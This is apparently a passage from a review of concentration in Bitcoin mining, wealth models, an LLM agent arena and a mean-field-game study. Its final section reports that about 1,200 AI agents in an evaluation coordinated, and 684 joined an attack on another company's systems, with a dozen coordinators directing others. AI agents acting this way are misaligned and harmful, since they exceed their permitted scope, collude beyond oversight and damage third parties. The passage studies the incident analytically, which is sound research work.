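Every Bitcoin transaction is public, so researchers can measure concentration in unusual detail, but it is hard to decide what counts as an agent. An address works like a bank account, and one person can have many. A miner is a person or company that runs the computers that add transactions to the public record. Most miners belong to a pool, which combines their computing power and divides the rewards among them, so that each earns small amounts often instead of a large amount rarely.

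*Do the rich get richer?* (Kondor, Pósfai and colleagues, 2013) studied the balances of Bitcoin addresses. The Gini coefficient of these balances settled at about 0.985, and about 6% of addresses held 94% of the bitcoins. Li and colleagues cite this as evidence that bitcoins accumulate among a small number of miners, but the study did not measure people or mining power.

When an address's balance rose over a month, the average gain was roughly proportional to $b^{0.857}$, where $b$ is the starting balance. An address with ten times the balance therefore gained about seven times as many bitcoins. Because larger balances grew by a smaller percentage, this growth on its own would slowly narrow the proportional gap between large and small balances. Falling balances are harder to interpret, because many users protect their privacy by emptying an address and moving what is left to a new one.

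Makarov and Schoar (2022), in *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market*, traced the reward payouts of most large mining pools between 2015 and early 2021 to identify the miners inside them. The top 10% of miners controlled about 90% of mining capacity. The top 0.1%, about 50 of roughly 50,000 miners, controlled close to half, so their average capacity was about 500 times the average for all miners. Even if those 50 were all the same size, the effective number of miners would be only about 200.

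The true figure may be lower still, because about half of the capacity belonged to miners who collected their rewards through exchange accounts, and Makarov and Schoar had to count each of those addresses as a separate miner. *A Deep Dive into Bitcoin Mining Pools* (Romiti, Judmayer and colleagues, 2019) had found a similar pattern in three of the four largest pools, where 20 or fewer actors in each pool received over half of the payouts. Some miners appeared to work in all three pools at once.

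The pools themselves have become more concentrated since 2017. The first three rows below come from *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* (2025), an analysis by the open-source developer b10c, and the last row comes from the data service Hashrate Index.

| Period | Two largest pools | Six largest pools |
|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | under 30% | under 65% |
| 2019 to 2022 | about 35% | about 75% |
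| December 2023 | over 55% | 90% |
| Around October 2026 | 48% | 85% |

The last row covers only about a week, in which luck alone typically moves a large pool's share by 1.4 percentage points. For a whole month in mid-2026, D-Central's *Bitcoin Mining Pool Centralization* gives an index that corresponds to 6.7 effective pools. D-Central labels this "unconcentrated", although the three largest pools mined 58% of the blocks.

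Some of the small pools may not be independent. b10c reports that several of them send their miners almost the same work as AntPool, the second largest pool, does, and assumes that they relay AntPool's jobs under their own names. Counting them as part of AntPool raises the share of the top six to between 96% and 99% for the two years before April 2025. If the same pools still belonged to the group in mid-2026, AntPool's group and Foundry, the largest pool, together had about 56%, based on the shares in Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison*, compared with 46% for AntPool and Foundry alone.

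A large pool doesn't own its members' computers, and its members can leave, so pool shares are a poor guide to who is getting rich. They do matter for control of the ledger, because the pool's operator decides which transactions go into a block. Studies don't always distinguish pools from the miners in them. *How the interplay between power concentration, competition, and propagation affects the resource efficiency of distributed ledgers* (2024) reports a clear trend towards concentration among "miners", but those it names, such as Antpool and BTCC, are pools. The Gini coefficient is particularly unhelpful for pools because, as *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* (2025) points out, it is zero when a single entity controls everything.

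Pools also weaken the mechanism in the mining game of Li and colleagues, where richer miners get ahead because they worry less about risk. If a pool makes rewards a hundredth as large and a hundred times as frequent, the percentage gap between what a payment is worth to a rich miner and to a poor one also falls to about a hundredth of its former size. The concentration among real miners seems more likely to come from cheaper electricity or better machines, which help miners both inside and outside a pool.

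### What happens when the price changes

These records can test the mining game's prediction that a higher Bitcoin price makes miners' wealth more concentrated. Makarov and Schoar found that mining capacity became less concentrated after sharp price rises and more concentrated after falls. From 2015 to 2017, fewer than 50 miners typically accounted for half of total capacity. The number reached 250 at the beginning of 2018, after a steep price rise, and was below 50 again by the end of 2020.

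Concentration also increased after July 2016 and May 2020, when Bitcoin's rules halved the reward for each block. This is a cleaner comparison because the timing of these cuts doesn't depend on what miners do. In the model, halving the reward has the same effect as halving the price, so it should reduce concentration. But these are only two events, and the model's result is about wealth, while the records show capacity.

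Makarov and Schoar attribute this to small miners entering when mining pays well and leaving when it doesn't, while large miners stay in business throughout. Li and colleagues keep the number of miners fixed, so a higher price in their model can't attract new ones, though they do find that wealth is less concentrated when there are more miners. Their model may therefore be right about how price affects concentration in a fixed population but wrong about the direction in a real one, because entry outweighs that effect.

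### Farms and municipalities

Bartolucci and Bauermann motivate their theory of a rising critical size with two populations that compete for a nearly fixed resource. In the United States, the number of farms and the area of farmland grew together during the westward expansion. Since the mid-20th century, the area has stayed roughly constant, while farms have become fewer and, on average, larger. Germany's population has been roughly constant since 1995, and its municipalities have also become fewer and larger.

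The model matches the records less closely than it seems to. When the total is fixed, the average farm size is that total divided by the number of farms, so a rising average and a falling number of farms are the same fact. Bartolucci and Bauermann acknowledge that mergers account for part of the decline in both populations, whereas in the model an agent disappears only after losing everything it has to the others. Mergers can also happen without any bias towards the large. If 1,000 equal farms merge in pairs, the number halves and the average size doubles, but the 500 remaining farms are still equal.

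Growth by size is better evidence. Between 2000 and 2022, German municipalities above a certain size grew on average, while those below it shrank. The theory calls this threshold the critical size. Its distinctive claim is that the critical size rises over time, which a single average over the whole period can't show. A simple test would be to plot growth against size separately for the 2000s and the 2010s. If the critical size was the same in both decades, the cause might be something other than a contest between municipalities, such as young people moving to places with universities.

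Bartolucci and Bauermann don't fit the model to either population, so they have no estimates of the bias or the exponent $\alpha$ from which to predict how fast the critical size should rise.

### Why a good fit does not identify the mechanism

We can compare exchange models with national wealth data more directly. In the model of Bouchaud and Mézard, the distribution of wealth relative to the average depends on a single number, $\mu$. Setting $\mu$ to 1.43 gives the richest 1% of people 30% of all wealth, as in the American data that Krusell and Smith used, and determines the rest of the distribution. We calculated this fit from the model's formula; it is not a published result. The table compares this fit with the saving model with three discount factors.

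| | Exchange model, $\mu = 1.43$ | Saving model, three discount factors | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the richest 1% | 30% | 24% | 30% |
| Share of the richest 20% | 71% | 88% | 79% |
| Gini coefficient of wealth | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

The exchange model underestimates the share of the richest 20% by eight percentage points and the Gini coefficient by 0.12, partly because almost nobody in it ends up with close to nothing. The saving model overestimates the share of the richest 20% by nine points and underestimates that of the richest 1% by six. Both fits are imprecise and would improve with an extra parameter, but the models differ in how people become rich. Everybody in the exchange model is alike and luck makes some people rich, while the rich in the saving model are mostly people who are slightly more patient.

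Even if a model fit the distribution of American wealth perfectly, the fit wouldn't show whether people were optimizing anything, because the model of Degond and colleagues, in which agents respond to costs, produces the same distribution as Bouchaud and Mézard's, in which they don't.

Even within a single model, the distribution doesn't determine how fast fortunes change. $\mu$ depends only on the ratio of spending to the square of investment luck, so luck of 10% a year with spending of 0.43% gives the same distribution as luck of 20% with spending of 1.7%. Fortunes rise and fall four times as quickly in the second case.

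The choice of curve is often uncertain too. Kondor and colleagues fitted a power law, the usual description of large fortunes, to Bitcoin balances above about 50 bitcoins. They judged the fit unconvincing and found that a stretched exponential, whose tail eventually falls off faster, described the whole range much better. A researcher who looked only at the tail could have taken the power-law fit as support for a model such as Bouchaud and Mézard's.

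Researchers need to follow the same agents over time to tell the explanations apart. If patience drives inequality, people who save more should keep pulling ahead, whereas if luck does, today's winners should be no more likely than others to earn high returns next year. Outside shocks, such as the halvings for miners, also help distinguish the explanations.

### A live arena with 22 agents

AI agents have left far fewer records of this kind. *Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena* covers nine days in October 2026 on a platform with 22 agents, each running a different language model. The agents build chains of reasoning together. An agent earns credits when it adds a step, called a node, and when others build on its nodes.

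The Gini coefficient was about 0.58 for the agents' scores (95% interval 0.41 to 0.72) and 0.75 for the number of nodes they created (0.57 to 0.84). The intervals are very wide because there were only 22 agents. The four highest scorers had 49% of the total score, or 57% if some of the accounts belong to the same operator. The top ten had over 92%.

Much of this inequality comes from the reward rules. Agents that write new nodes face a progressive tax, but an agent whose earlier node becomes popular receives a return that grows in proportion to the number of continuations. An agent can therefore become rich from a few popular nodes without any inclination to accumulate. One agent scored 7,782 with eight nodes, while another scored 178 with 3,533 nodes.

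The rules also changed during the study. On 19 October, the top four agents had 97% of the total score. Over the next two days, the operator lowered the top tax rate from 98% to 75%, raised the rewards for several types of contribution, and replaced the software that selected agents' actions, which had a built-in preference for one type of action. By 22 October, the top four's share had fallen to about half. The changes came too close together to separate their effects, and the new software could have altered the distribution even if the agents were no more or less acquisitive than before.

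The incentives agents faced sometimes differed from those the operator had announced. A bonus that was supposed to multiply a reward by ten typically multiplied it by 2.85. If the creator of a node extended it first, no other agent could earn the bonus on that node later.

The first author created the platform, runs it and made the rule changes. According to the paper, this author operates none of the 22 accounts, but the paper also describes three test nodes that the author created through one of those accounts. The arena is also a poor match for a mean-field game because it has so few agents and they all run different models. The shares of the top four and top ten imply that the effective number of agents is at most 11.

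### A mean-field game fitted to an incident

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents in an evaluation at OpenAI coordinated with one another, and 684 of them took part in an attack on another company's systems. *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) fitted a series of mean-field games to the records of when each agent arrived, joined and left.

In these models, each agent decides when to join, if at all. Its decision depends on a belief $\pi$, a probability that the agent assigns to a fact about the evaluation that would make joining worthwhile. In the version without any interaction between agents, joining pays only if

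$$\pi > \frac{\eta}{\eta + \psi_n},$$

where $\eta$ is the risk the agent sees in joining and $\psi_n$ measures how useful joining has become after $n$ public discoveries. Each discovery raises $\psi_n$ and so lowers the belief that an agent needs in order to join.

For 32 hours, about 22% of the agents present were taking part. The share then rose to 92% within about 13 hours. A jump like this looks like herding, and the softmax model of a population would produce one if agents were strongly drawn to do what others do. In Graber's first model, participation mostly discourages others from joining. Each additional participant makes it more likely that somebody will find something useful to everyone, so the others gain by waiting.

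That model gave all agents the same belief. It reproduced the total number of participants and the time of the jump, but not the long plateau before it. In the model, about 300 agents joined in the busiest hour, compared with 100 in reality. An S-shaped curve with three parameters fitted the data better.

The fit improved greatly once agents had different beliefs and the model took the times of six discoveries from the records. In one of the best versions, agents don't interact. Each discovery doubles $\psi_n$, and the belief an agent needs to join falls from 0.91 at the start to 0.135 after the sixth discovery. Agents with beliefs above 0.91 join immediately and form the plateau. Those below 0.135 never join, and the rest join in stages as the discoveries occur. This version matches five of the six features that Graber chose in advance but misses the sixth, the final level of participation,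 which it puts at 83% instead of 92%.

Its error is about half that of the S-shaped curve, although the curve didn't include information about when the discoveries happened. Nobody measured the agents' beliefs; Graber chose their median and spread to fit the record. A version with some interaction fits about as well, so the analysis doesn't rule out positive feedback between agents. But it shows that hundreds of agents can join within a day without such feedback if they receive the same news and have different thresholds for acting on it.

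The mean-field models failed when they had to generate the discoveries themselves. Graber let the chance of a discovery rise with the number of participating agents. In the version with a single discovery, the discovery came a median of 11 hours after the jump it was supposed to cause. No agents search until at least one has joined, and agents that expect a discovery to benefit everyone prefer to let others make it.

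Roughly a dozen agents made the discoveries and directed others, about 100 reproduced and packaged the results, and around 700 used them. The mean field describes this last group, whose members were largely interchangeable and responded to public information. Graber suggests treating the coordinators as major players in future work, since they were not interchangeable with the rest.

Some of the agents that responded may have acted on direct instructions rather than public news. Graber proposes comparing agents that arrived at the same hour with the same time remaining, some with an assignment that originated with a coordinator and some without. The public data don't show who assigned work to whom. They also don't show whether the coordinators differed slightly from the other agents from the beginning or became influential because they happened to make the first discoveries.
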